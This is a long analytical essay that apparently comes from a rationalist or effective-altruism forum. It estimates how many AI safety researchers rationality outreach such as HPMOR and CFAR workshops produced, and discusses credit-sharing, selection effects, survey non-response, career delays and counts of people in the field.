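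If either was enough, HPMOR adds a whole researcher when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to half a researcher. If Tom needed both, it adds nothing when it comes first and a whole researcher when it comes second, so the average is the same.

| | Counterfactual effect of HPMOR | Counterfactual effect of the group | Sum | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either was enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
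| Tom needed both | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ |

Sempere illustrates the first row with calculus. Newton and Leibniz each invented it, so the world would have had it even if one of them had not, and counting counterfactual effects gives neither any credit. Shapley values always add up to the total result and give equal shares to contributors who play equal parts.

However, the two rows of the table have very different implications for funders. If the group would have recruited Tom anyway, money spent on giving him HPMOR is wasted, but if he needed both, withdrawing the novel loses a researcher. The Shapley value is a half in both cases, so a funder can't use it to tell which situation applies. It divides credit for researchers who already exist, which is useful when several organisations report their results and somebody wants a total without duplicates.

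The two questions can have very different answers for the same person. Ben Hoffman, a writer on effective altruism whom CFAR also profiled, guessed that without CFAR and the surrounding rationality community he would have been earning money to donate, perhaps in finance, instead of working directly on existential risk. That suggests a counterfactual effect close to one whole person. But when he divided the credit for the changes in his thinking that led to the work, he gave about 20% to CFAR directly and another 40% to the wider community, leaving 40% for everything else.

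Sempere argues that Shapley values are also better for making decisions. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or separately fund two $1,000 projects that do 10 units each. If they fund the joint project, each can claim an effect of 15, which looks better than 10, but the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values would be 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so comparing these values would lead them to the better choice. A commenter on the EA Forum post replied that a full counterfactual calculation would reach the same answer, because it would count drawing Bob away from something better against Alice's impact. Another commenter doubted that organisations do this in practice.

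Sharing credit can lead to bad decisions when other people's contributions are already in place. The Forum post describes a small action that tips a nearly finished project into success and produces $1 billion of benefits. If the action costs $2 and gets only a billionth of the credit, or $1, it looks like a bad deal, so it isn't taken and the $1 billion is lost. A defender of sharing credit can answer that the earlier contributions are now fixed, so only one decision remains to be valued, and Sempere notes that for a single contributor the Shapley value equals the counterfactual effect. That is fair, but a funder choosing whether to print more copies of HPMOR should then treat today's university groups and careers advice as given and ask what the copies would add.

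Shapley values also depend on how contributors are grouped. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates three million people and a charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity is credited with 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 for the same work. In Tom's case, outreach gets half the credit if it counts as one contributor and his university group as the other. If he needed HPMOR, LessWrong, a CFAR workshop and the group, and each counts separately, outreach gets three-quarters.

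Shapley values also require much more information than the counterfactual effect, which compares only two worlds. They need the result for every combination of influences. Ryan Kidd's list of seven influences gives 128 combinations, and hardly anyone can say what they would have done in even one of them. Sempere acknowledges that exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, and he had no good answer to whether the exercise is "bean counting".

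The more direct way to count the researchers who came from rationality outreach is to treat all of the outreach as one thing and imagine the world without it. This avoids counting anyone twice, under both HPMOR and CFAR, and removes the need to list the contributors. But as the Forum post points out, one has to ask what other people would have done in that world, rather than assume they would have acted as they really did. For example, Tom's university group might not exist if its founder had never read HPMOR, or another group might have formed in its place.

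Organisations that publish separate figures still need a way to divide credit for the people they share. The 2020 survey split credit equally between MIRI and CFAR for both the summer fellows programme and the AIRCS workshops. Open Philanthropy described such splits as subjective judgements and used the same approach elsewhere, for example by dividing the credit for 80,000 Hours' coaching equally between the organisation and the coach.

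An equal split is a sensible way to avoid double counting, and it matches the Shapley value if neither organisation could have run the programme alone. If MIRI could have run a programme half as good without CFAR, MIRI's share would be three-quarters, and an equal split would give CFAR too much credit. Garrabrant came through the summer fellows programme, so under an equal split the 0.2 of a researcher suggested for him becomes 0.1 for each organisation. He still counts as 0.2 in a total for all rationality outreach, because the programme was part of that outreach.

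## Selection effects: who comes, who answers and who is missing

All these figures come from an unusual group of people. They chose to read a very long novel or go to a workshop, they answered a survey about their careers, and most were still in touch with the community when the survey arrived. Each of these steps distorts the count (a selection effect). Some raise it and others lower it.

### Who comes

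CFAR's workshops drew people who were already close to AI safety. CFAR found that all 12 of the AI safety people it profiled had known about the subject before attending. It was already a major focus for eight of them, and some had done research with MIRI. Staff had also recognised most of the 22 people profiled as especially promising when they first arrived. In the alumni survey, CFAR identified an increase in expected impact (IEI) for 32% of the people it knew to have been involved in effective altruism or rationality beforehand, compared with 14% of the others.

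These figures fit two different accounts of what the workshops did. People who were already involved may have been heading for this sort of work anyway and simply attended a workshop along the way. Or the workshop may work best on people who are already interested, because they know which organisations exist and only need help deciding. In the invented example below, 100 people of each kind attend, and the outcomes are the same under both accounts.

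| | Became researchers | Would have done so anyway, if they were already on their way | Would have done so anyway, if the workshop works best on the interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people already involved | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| 100 newcomers | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Researchers due to the workshop | | 4 | 14 |

CFAR could observe only outcomes and had to rely on alumni's own accounts for the rest. The count of 159 IEIs is too high if the people who were already involved would mostly have got there without the workshop. But if the workshop works best on people who are already interested, their prior involvement is no reason to lower the count.

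Part of the gap may come from how CFAR judged careers. It decided which ones counted as high-impact, and it acknowledged that it was especially likely to underrate people whose view of the world differed from its own. A newcomer who became a much better epidemiologist might not have been counted as having a high-impact career.

The overall rate was 17.8% of all alumni. The rates of 32% for alumni with prior involvement and 14% for the rest average to that only if about a fifth of alumni had been involved beforehand. That fifth would account for about 60 of the 159 IEIs, so most of the IEIs came from people whom CFAR had not recorded as involved. Prior involvement seems to matter much more for AI safety research than for the donations and meetup groups that make up much of the total.

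Growth mindset, the belief that one can change in important ways, is a clearer example of selection. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, alumni of CFAR's workshops scored higher on it than other respondents. But Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* measured the trait in participants before they attended a workshop and again about a year later, and found no significant change. Participants averaged 3.04 on a four-point scale before the workshop, already above the 2.86 that alumni had averaged in the LessWrong survey. So the trait probably made people more likely to attend, though Keys's sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the workshop.

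Self-selection continues after the workshop. Among alumni with an IEI, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or gone to an alumni event since April 2015, and 29% had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR. Both figures were 7% among survey respondents without an IEI. CFAR warned that enthusiasm might explain both the continued involvement and the impact. The same doubt applies to its AI programmes. They made up about a ninth of its programmes, but four of the nine people profiled for technical work had found one of them the most influential part of their involvement.

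All this is a reason to give CFAR less credit, but not necessarily to give less to rationality outreach as a whole. The 12 people in AI safety had heard about AI risk somewhere, and CFAR did not publish where. A student might read the Sequences in 2010, start to worry about AI as a result, and arrive at a workshop in 2014 with AI already a major focus before joining MIRI. Comparing her only with people who were equally interested in AI when the workshop began gives a fair estimate of the workshop's effect, but leaves out the effect of the Sequences. Measuring the effect of the outreach as a whole would require comparing people who were alike before any of them had read Yudkowsky, and nobody has a list of those people.

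### Who answers

About half of CFAR's 894 alumni did not answer the impact survey, and a quarter of those who did wrote too little to judge. CFAR's rate of 18% counts nearly all of the nonrespondents, and that quarter of respondents, as having no IEI. Other assumptions would raise the rate, by an amount that can be calculated by assuming 447 nonrespondents.

| Assumption | Alumni with an IEI | Share of all 894 |
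|---|---|---|
| Non-respondents had no gains | 159 | 18% |
| Non-respondents gained half as often as respondents | about 240 | 27% |
| Non-respondents gained as often as respondents | about 320 | 36% |
| The same, and respondents who wrote too little gained as often as those who wrote enough | about 420 | 47% |

(The higher figures are slightly too high, because CFAR added a few of the 159 after conversations and not all of them need have answered the survey.)

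The published 18% therefore rests on the most pessimistic assumption about people who were silent, and CFAR's real rate could be twice as high even if every answer was judged correctly. The bottom row is hard to believe, though, because someone whose career CFAR had transformed would probably have written more than a line about it.

Keys faced the same problem in the longitudinal study, where 135 of 196 people (69%) answered the second survey, and tried several ways to deal with it. The respondents had improved by 0.54 standard deviations on a scale combining the measures that had changed. If the other 61 people had not changed at all, the average improvement across all 196 would be 0.37 standard deviations. Keys thought this estimate was too pessimistic, although some of those who didn't answer might have got worse.

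The order in which people replied was a better clue, since those who need several reminders are probably more like those who never reply. The first tenth to reply had improved by 1.29, far more than the rest. After that, the improvement barely declined from early to late repliers, and extrapolating this trend to the people who never replied gave an estimated average of 0.51 for the whole group. CFAR also kept contacting non-respondents from the two latest workshops until 42 of 48 people had answered, and the average improvement in those workshops was again 0.54. That is reassuring, but it compares two workshops with the whole sample. A stricter check would have compared the people who answered only after the extra contact with the others from the same workshops.

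The true IEI rate would be much nearer 36% than 18% if the impact survey worked the same way as the longitudinal study, but there are good reasons to doubt that it did. Only half of alumni answered the impact survey, and CFAR asked them directly whether it had increased their impact, so people with nothing to report had an obvious reason not to respond. The longitudinal study's questions were about current mood and habits, which anyone can answer. A rate of around a quarter seems a sensible guess.

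Correcting for people who didn't fill in a form should raise the number of researchers less than the number of IEIs. CFAR worked closely with MIRI and would have known if an alumnus had joined its staff, even without a form, so doubling the count of 15 in the MIRI category would be a mistake. Scaling up the count of 28 on a technical AI safety career path is more reasonable, because CFAR could easily have lost touch with a student in another country taking machine learning courses.

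### Who is missing

Non-response hardly matters in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, where 217 of 242 people answered. If 22 of the 217 (10%) had named a particular influence, and none of the 25 who didn't answer would have, the share would fall only to 9%. Open Philanthropy suspected that people on the fringes of its social network had been a little less likely to reply, which would make the figures for effective altruism and related communities slightly too high.

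The invitations are a much bigger problem. Under the guidance, advisers were to suggest people they would personally spend at least a few hours a year helping. They also had to value each person enough to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see that person magically barred from the field. Advisers can only feel that way about people they know or have heard good things about.

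Open Philanthropy also wanted people who knew effective altruism and related ideas well enough, or were close enough to someone in the community, that they wouldn't find such a probing survey strange. It counted parts of rationalist thought among those ideas, so people almost had to be familiar with what the outreach had spread to be invited. A researcher who had come to AI safety from a university machine-learning group and had never met anyone from either community was unlikely to be invited. The share of people crediting rationality outreach is therefore too high as an estimate for the whole field.

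Rose described the results as "primarily data about success stories", with very little about people who turned back or were put off before they started. A count of current researchers should exclude someone who spent three years in AI safety and then left. But excluding them makes the outreach look more efficient than it was, because the calculation leaves out the money and effort spent on them.

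People who were put off are a more serious omission. Suppose the outreach brings 30 people into the field and repels ten others who would otherwise have entered. The net effect is 20, but a survey of the field would find 30 because the ten aren't there to be counted. Rose thought that people who were partly repelled might still be in the sample, and rationalist organisations and writing did attract more complaints than the others, even from people who had stayed. Some people were therefore probably repelled, but the complaints don't show how many.

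### Letting chance decide who attends

An experiment could deal with both those who would have entered anyway and those who were put off. The organisers of a workshop choose twice as many good applicants as they have places for, draw lots, and some years later find out what everyone is doing. Only luck separates the two groups, so the effect is the difference between them:

*effect per person = share of those offered a place who became researchers − share of those turned away who became researchers*

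Assigning workshop places by lottery measures the net effect, because anyone the workshop put off the field lowers the share of AI safety researchers in the group offered places. Respondents also don't have to guess what they would have done without the workshop. However, the organisers have to trace both groups equally well, which is hard because people who lost the lottery have little reason to answer the organisers' emails.

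In 2012, CFAR randomly admitted 15 applicants to its early minicamps and used 17 others as controls. It surveyed both groups at the start and a year later, and sent questionnaires to their friends. Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly improve. CFAR had expected this from such a small trial, and said it had asked many questions to find out which were worth testing properly. According to Keys, scores on brief measures of emotional stability and confidence in solving problems did rise significantly. Keys also cautioned that with few participants and many outcomes, some apparent effects will be flukes, and real ones will look larger than they are.

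CFAR has published no result on whether anyone in either group went into AI safety, and the trial was far too small to settle the question. Even if none of the 17 controls had become researchers, at least four of the 15 participants (27%) would have had to for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is several times the most generous estimate of the rate among CFAR's alumni in 2017.

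CFAR planned to run more randomised admissions, but its 2015 longitudinal study had no control group. Keys explained that a control group would have meant finding people who wanted to attend a workshop and keeping them away for a year, and that doing without one allowed a much larger sample. The study was not designed to examine participants' impact on the world, and it did not track whether anyone entered AI safety.

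A waiting list would be kinder, since everybody eventually gets a place. It works well for outcomes that appear within months, such as mood, but badly for research careers, because the people on the list will have attended long before most of the first group could have finished a doctorate.

Organisers of selective programmes can admit applicants by lottery. Economists randomised admission to summer science programmes for under-represented high-school students at an elite technical institution, and found that students offered places were more likely to graduate from elite colleges and to earn degrees in scientific or technical subjects.

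Sempere's tentative draft, *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, considers what a trial of ESPR, a European summer rationality camp, would need. Sempere had been a student and then a junior counsellor there. With 20 to 30 students a year, even four years of perfect responses and 60 controls would not be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of many of the changes CFAR measured in 2015. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would be detectable with 20 students and 20 controls answering each year.

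It is even harder to study whether someone becomes a researcher, because so few people do. If 5% of similar teenagers would become AI safety researchers without the camp and 10% would with it, a trial would need about 430 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 students per group each year, recruiting them would take more than 14 years.

Sempere also saw practical difficulties with the trial. Applicants who are turned away may read Yudkowsky and Bostrom on their own, or get into SPARC, a similar camp, so the trial would compare a lot of outreach with a little and understate the total effect. The organisers would have to refuse strong applicants a second time if they reapplied. The staff would also have to turn away one of the two best applicants in a given year, which he expected them to resent. He considered letting the staff keep their 20 favourites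 and draw lots only among the next 20, but that would leave ten students in each group, too few to learn much from.

### Applicants just above and below the bar

When a workshop did not assign places by lottery, its past admission decisions can sometimes be used instead to estimate its effect. If it had 25 places, the applicants ranked 24th and 25th were probably very similar to those ranked 26th and 27th, but only the first two attended. Comparing applicants near the cutoff, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, removes most of the difference in promise between those admitted and those rejected. Comparing all the applicants would exaggerate the workshop's effect, because staff admitted those they thought most promising.

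The organisers of the first minicamp, in 2011, came close to doing this. They admitted the 25 people they most wanted, and their control group was people who had passed the first round of screening but not the last. They knew that the groups differed, and not always in ways that favoured those admitted. Younger applicants were less likely to get in because they had fewer achievements, but they probably had more room to grow. The organisers also recorded which rejected applicants had come closest to getting in. One event's near misses are too few to show an effect on careers, and CFAR's 2017 impact report did not use them.

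Comparing applicants on either side of the admission bar becomes more promising with several years of workshops. CFAR had hundreds of alumni by 2017 and recognised many of the best when they arrived, which suggests that staff had rated them in some way. If the ratings and the rejected applications survive, somebody could look up what accepted and rejected applicants do now. Most AI safety researchers have a public profile or published papers, so this would not depend on survey responses.

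The result would apply only to borderline applicants. That helps a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, because borderline applicants would fill them. The result is less useful for judging the workshops' record, because an applicant like Scott Garrabrant, who had already made progress on MIRI's problems, was presumably well above the admission threshold.

### Giving books to young mathematicians

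Books are easier to randomise than workshops, because teenagers who don't receive a prize they had never heard of have no reason to feel rejected. The grant for giving HPMOR to mathematics olympiad participants looks like an obvious opportunity to do this. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the $28,000 was meant to supply copies to about 650 people at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg, or roughly $43 each. The fund's managers recommended the grant, but a private donor paid for it before the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose approval was required, had decided.

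Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the case for the grant, argued that a substantial number of the community's top people had entered it through HPMOR, including some of that round's grantees and some of the people awarding the grants. This evidence again comes from success stories and leaves out readers who enjoyed the novel but went into unrelated careers. Habryka separately argued for choosing olympiad participants because they are extremely able and have not yet committed to a university or a career.

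The plan was to give every participant a copy, which would have left no one at the same event to compare them with. The pandemic then forced the 2020 olympiad to be held remotely. Nobody has published a follow-up of the recipients' careers. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 of the fund's grants from that period about two years on, mostly by searching the web. He judged 11 to have done at least as well as expected and found very little information about six. He published only two of the individual verdicts, and neither was on the books. One was on a grant for Rob Miles's AI safety videos, whose average audience had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere called the grant a success, but thought the most important question was probably whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which was still uncertain.

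A partial comparison may still be possible, because the names of international olympiad contestants are public. In a few years, somebody could check whether contestants from the events where books were handed out are more likely to work in AI safety than contestants from the years before and after. The field's rapid growth would obscure any difference, and 650 people is a small sample. If 1% of contestants would become AI safety researchers without the book, an experiment that gave the book to a random half of 650 people could just about detect a rise to 5%.

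Even that assumes that everyone given the book reads it and nobody else does. Suppose instead that half of the recipients read it and a fifth of the others read it online. If reading it raises the chance of a research career from 1% to 5%, then 3% of recipients and 1.8% of the others would have one, and detecting the difference would take about 2,500 people in each group.

A separate Russian project has worked on that scale. Since December 2022, its volunteers have sent HPMOR to winners of international and Russian olympiads who ask for it. By 2025 they had contact details for about 1,500 students and former students, including more than 60 medallists from the international mathematics or computing olympiads. They had done very little to follow up with them, but they had told some who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, and a couple became fellows.

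In May 2026, *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* reported that over half of those who rated the books gave them ten out of ten. These raters had asked for the novel and cared enough to rate it, so their scores are bound to be higher than the average winner's would be. The scores also measure enjoyment rather than careers. The volunteers still had about 5,500 copies to give away. They could run the experiment that the 2019 grant could not provide by offering the copies to a randomly chosen half of the next few thousand winners and keeping the names of the other half for comparison.

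## The delay between first contact and a research career

A 17-year-old who received HPMOR from the Russian volunteers in December 2022 is now about 21 and probably still at university. A survey of those first recipients today would find hardly any AI safety researchers, even if the novel had led a good number of them toward the field. Statisticians call it censoring when a survey comes before people have had time to reach the outcome. Correcting for it requires knowing how long people usually take, and there is little evidence on that.

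### How long it takes to get noticed

The best figures come from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which asked people how old they were when they first learned about effective altruism or adjacent ideas such as rationality. Among the 90% who answered, the median age was 20 and the mean about 21. According to Rose, 27% had learned about these ideas by age 18, and 9% by 16. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age for them to do so. This is weak evidence for outreach through novels and summer camps, because people who are glad they found an idea tend to wish they had found it sooner.

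Subtracting the ages puts the median first exposure in 2015, so a typical respondent was about 25 when surveyed. Rose had hoped to capture mainly influences since mid-2017, but the answers went back further. Rose concluded that after first hearing of the ideas, people often took two to four years to reach the kind of involvement that would lead an adviser to recommend them.

A research job may come later still, since an adviser can notice a promising student who is years from finishing a doctorate. The estimate is probably too short even for getting noticed, because anyone who heard the ideas in 2015 and needed eight years was still unknown to the advisers in 2020. Growth in the number of people hearing the ideas shortens the estimate further. Suppose half of all recruits take two years to get noticed and half take six, while the number of people hearing the ideas doubles every two years.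 Four times as many people heard them two years ago as six years ago, so 80% of those who get noticed this year took only two years. The average delay among everyone noticed this year is then 2.8 years, although the true average is four.

Figures from the EA Survey are consistent with a delay of several years. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's methods, someone who appears to be on the survey's team wrote that only about 25% of the survey's most engaged respondents, and only 20% of those employed by effective altruism organisations, had joined the movement after 2017. But early members who lost interest have mostly stopped answering surveys, so those who remain would look unusually committed even if nobody took long to get involved.

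A survey like Rose's undercounts the effects of outreach that takes years to work. A seventeen-year-old who went to the summer camp ESPR in 2017 was only about 20 when the survey went out, and few advisers would have heard of them. Rose described the respondents as people of "medium recency" and warned that the survey would miss more of an influence's effects if that influence had mostly affected people who arrived earlier or later.

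### Krakovna, Kidd and Hobbhahn

Victoria Krakovna, whom CFAR profiled in January 2017, took at most five and a half years to get from a workshop to a research job. She had read rationalist material online but had not thought much about AI safety when she attended a forerunner of CFAR's workshops in summer 2011. That autumn she moved to Boston for a doctorate and contacted people she had met at the workshop. Conversations in their circle led her to take the danger from AI more seriously. In 2013 she helped start a group house called Citadel, where she met Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark. The three of them and two others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on existential risks, in March 2014. At FLI's conference in January 2015 she met the leaders of DeepMind. She joined DeepMind's safety team after finishing her doctorate, according to FLI's *Victoria Krakovna*, and was working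 there by January 2017.

A survey in 2013 would have recorded her as a doctoral student who shared a house with people worried about AI. In 2014 it would have recorded her as the co-founder of an organisation, where she coordinated volunteers. Only her later job at DeepMind clearly makes her a researcher under the definition used here.

Most of the steps in between involved people she had met because of the outreach, so the delay does little to weaken the case that the outreach contributed to her career. She guessed that without CFAR she would have been less likely to become heavily involved in the Boston community, and that without that community she would have been less likely to work on AI safety. But the combined effect of two such steps is smaller than the effect of either one. To use invented figures, suppose the workshop raised her chance of getting heavily involved from 40% to 80%,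 and heavy involvement raised her chance of a safety career from 10% to 50%. Each step adds 40 percentage points, but the workshop raises her chance of a safety career by only 16, from 26% to 42%.

Ryan Kidd's path is harder to interpret. He had read HPMOR at school. Asya Bergal recounts that effective altruism brought him back to the idea of powerful AI around 2020, when he was doing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland and helping to run the effective altruism group there. His main concern moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then, after he read *The Precipice*, to AI. He took an introductory course in AI safety, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, and joined the pilot of MATS, which he has co-led since late 2022.

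HPMOR only began to appear in 2010, so he probably changed direction five to ten years after reading it. A follow-up study of its readers in, say, 2018 would have recorded him as a student with other concerns. The novel may have prepared him to take the argument seriously when he encountered it again, or *The Precipice* might have persuaded him even if he had never read the novel.

The longer the gap, the harder it is to tell whether the first contact led to the career, because other influences have had more time to reach the same person. If these other influences had a 5% chance each year of bringing in somebody like Kidd, the chance that they had done so would be about 10% after two years and 40% after ten. Kidd's double encounter is not unusual. Rose found that 13 of the 217 respondents (6%) had discovered two sets of these ideas independently, often rationality and effective altruism.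 Rose guessed that the real share was much higher, because the survey hadn't really asked about it.

The reason someone entered the field can be fairly clear even after a long delay. In 2015, during Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, somebody handed him *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a grant, and he later founded the research organisation Apollo. Seven years passed between the book and the grant, but he spent much of that time training for the work. Asking people about their career plans every year or two would identify someone like Hobbhahn long before a count of jobs would. It would also show that Kidd had changed direction after joining an effective altruism group.

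### Counting too early

The correction for censoring is simple:

*eventual researchers = researchers found so far ÷ share of eventual researchers who have arrived*

Suppose a survey four years after a workshop finds ten researchers among the participants. If 40% of those who will ever become researchers have done so by then, there will be 25 in the end (10 ÷ 0.4). The 40% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

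| Share assumed to have arrived after four years | Eventual researchers, if the survey finds ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 12 or 13 |

An error of ten percentage points in the share would change the estimated total from 25 to either 20 or 33. Even if the share is exactly 40% and people arrive independently, chance variation means that finding ten after four years is compatible with a final total of about 15 to 41, at the 95% level.

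The problem is much worse for recent participants. If only 5% of those who will eventually become researchers have done so after one year, each researcher found represents 20 eventual researchers, and finding two instead of one by chance raises the estimate from 20 to 40.

An investigator could estimate the share from an early group whose careers have mostly settled, such as people who attended workshops in 2012. But those people had very few employers to apply to. People who decided to enter AI safety in 2022 probably needed less time, because they could apply to training programmes, several research organisations and the safety teams of large companies. If so, an investigator who applied the 2012 group's timing to the 2022 group would overestimate how many of its members were still going to become researchers.

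In December 2019, CFAR reported that twelve graduates of AIRCS, its workshop programme with MIRI, had taken safety jobs or internships. The programme was less than two years old, so if the workshops were spread evenly over that period, the average graduate had attended only about eleven months earlier. CFAR (2019) expected more to follow, and noted that similar programmes had often had effects "that were a couple years delayed". Twelve is therefore probably well below the number who eventually entered the field. The correction for this delay may still be smaller than for a school camp, because many participants were programmers whom an employer could hire at once.

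### Counting too late

Waiting longer removes the censoring, but people leave the field in the meantime. Suppose all 25 researchers from the invented workshop eventually enter the field, ten in the first four years, ten in the next four and five in the four after that. Suppose also that a tenth of those in the field leave for good each year.

| Years after the workshop | Have ever entered the field | Still in it |
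|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 20 | 13 |
| 12 | 25 | 13 |
| 16 | 25 | 8 |

Surveys of the field four and sixteen years after the workshop would each find about eight of its 25 researchers. After four years, most of the others have not yet entered the field, and after sixteen, most of them have left it. No survey in the table finds much more than half of the 25.

Memory also fades. Some of Rose's respondents did not remember, or did not make clear, which of several sources they had encountered first, even though a typical respondent was looking back only about five years. Someone who read the Sequences in 2008 and answered the 2023 survey had to look back fifteen years. They might have forgotten an essay that mattered at the time or, knowing how their career turned out, remembered an essay as a turning point when it was one of many things they read that year.

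The delay is now less of a problem for measuring the earliest outreach. MIRI says that building communities such as the rationality community was part of its main focus from about 2006 to 2012. A student it reached in 2012 at age 20 is now about 34. Most people from those years who would become AI safety researchers have probably done so, and some have already left the field.

### What became of the researchers CFAR profiled

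CFAR's January 2017 case studies name people, so anyone can check what they did next. Krakovna is still a researcher at Google DeepMind (MATS, *Victoria Krakovna*) and was still posting about AI safety on LessWrong in 2026. The researchers at MIRI had more varied careers.

| Researcher | In January 2017 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind's safety team | Still there |
| Scott Garrabrant | Researcher at MIRI | Left in June 2024 to continue independently |
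| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Graduate student and MIRI research associate | Full-time researcher at MIRI by July 2017 |
| Jessica Taylor | Head of MIRI's machine learning agenda | Left MIRI by July 2017 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Research fellow at MIRI | Left MIRI by July 2017 and later managed a machine learning team at a lending company |

Taylor and LaVictoire joined MIRI in 2015. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that both had left within six months of the case studies. Soares, MIRI's director, had guessed that the institute would probably not have had a machine learning agenda without Taylor. MIRI cut back its work on that agenda in 2017 because the problems seemed less tractable than its other research, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). So the agenda was a real effect of recruiting her, but much of it did not last at MIRI. Taylor may have continued safety research elsewhere.

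LaVictoire moved into commercial work. The Org's career profile *Patrick LaVictoire* lists jobs at Lyft and Apple and a post at Upstart managing a team that generates loan terms. Benson-Tilsen had assumed that he would need several more years of education before he could contribute. At the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows programme he realised that he didn't need to wait, and two years later he was a full-time researcher, though a count in January 2017 would have classed him as a student.

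Garrabrant stayed at MIRI for eight and a half years. MIRI (2024) announced that he and the rest of its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical research, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

Given these dates, a head count ranks the two cases in the wrong order. On the earlier estimates, CFAR deserved half the credit for LaVictoire's entry and perhaps a fifth for Garrabrant's. But LaVictoire spent at most two and a half years at MIRI, so CFAR's half comes to about 1.25 researcher-years. A fifth of Garrabrant's eight and a half years is 1.7, even without counting his work since then or his earlier start.

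Counts by employer can also miss people who are still doing research. Anyone repeating CFAR's 2019 count at five organisations in July 2024 would have missed Garrabrant, who was still doing research, and would have had to account for the break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team that spring. Promotion can also remove people from a count, because the definition of a researcher used here excludes managers. Soares joined MIRI as a researcher in 2014, and MIRI's *Our Team* later listed him as president, guiding its strategy, though he still works on AI risk.

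### The 28 alumni who were still preparing

In 2017, CFAR classed 28 of its alumni as preparing for a technical AI safety career. No one has published a count of how many later entered one, and CFAR did not report whether any of them were among the researchers in its 2019 figures.

CFAR (2017) profiled 12 alumni mainly for their expected future work, and two of them had new jobs or accomplishments within about four months. This is only weak evidence of a short delay, because these were some of CFAR's most promising alumni and the accomplishments may not have been jobs.

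The 28 have now had more than nine years to reach a research post. If CFAR still has the list, somebody could probably look up most of the names in a day or two and record when each person first had a paid research post and when they left it. That would show what share of people "on a path" get a post and how many do so in each year, the figure missing from the correction for censoring. The sample would be small, and people already preparing in 2017 would get there sooner than someone who had just read a novel.

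Departure dates matter because a total can count everyone who ever entered the field or only those still in it. A count of entrants would include all five MIRI researchers in CFAR's case studies (the four in the table and Benya Fallenstein, whose later work is harder to trace), if the outreach gets credit for them. At most two of the five could still have been on MIRI's staff in July 2024. A survey of the whole field that month could also have included Garrabrant, and perhaps Taylor, but not LaVictoire if he was by then working only on commercial machine learning.

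Surveys of people in the field, such as Open Philanthropy's, can help estimate how many current researchers the outreach influenced. The number of influenced researchers who ever entered the field is that estimate divided by the share who have stayed. If 60 remain, then 80 entered if three-quarters have stayed, or 120 if half have.

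## From survey shares to a number of researchers

Between 11% and 21% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey put some part of rationality outreach among the four greatest influences on their careers. Turning that share into a number of researchers also requires knowing how many people work in the field and how much difference the outreach made to those who named it. Rough counts of the field exist, but nobody has measured the difference the outreach made, which is the more important figure.

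### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) has the fullest recent count. McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in September 2025, 600 of them in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he suggested about 580 for early 2024, assuming that the 400 had grown by 28% a year for a year and a half.

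McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications and made what he called an intuitive guess for each. His published lists include people who are not researchers. In the EA Forum version of his analysis, the 489 non-technical staff include 79 at advocacy groups such as Pause AI, 50 at the European AI Office (a regulator) and 15 at Open Philanthropy (a funder). Another 25 are at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a member of staff thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people and with 40. Removing all of these non-technical staff and the larger Apart entry leaves about 900 people.

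The list also omits people, and they may well outnumber those it wrongly includes. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of AI safety organisations, when much of the work happens in university departments and other places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed. A commenter on LessWrong noticed that his figures for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the true number was probably 50% to 100% higher than the latest count as well, which would mean a field of 1,650 to 2,200 people.

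Part of the upward revision, though, comes from a changed assumption about staffing. McAleese's old model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one assumes that it had its present staff from the day it opened. This adds people to earlier years even though no additional researchers were found, so 2,200 is better treated as a high figure than as a correction.

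Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. The closest is a partial count in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for it, and found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000 people. McAleese had 105 at the first three companies and none at xAI. At Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people and McAleese had 40.

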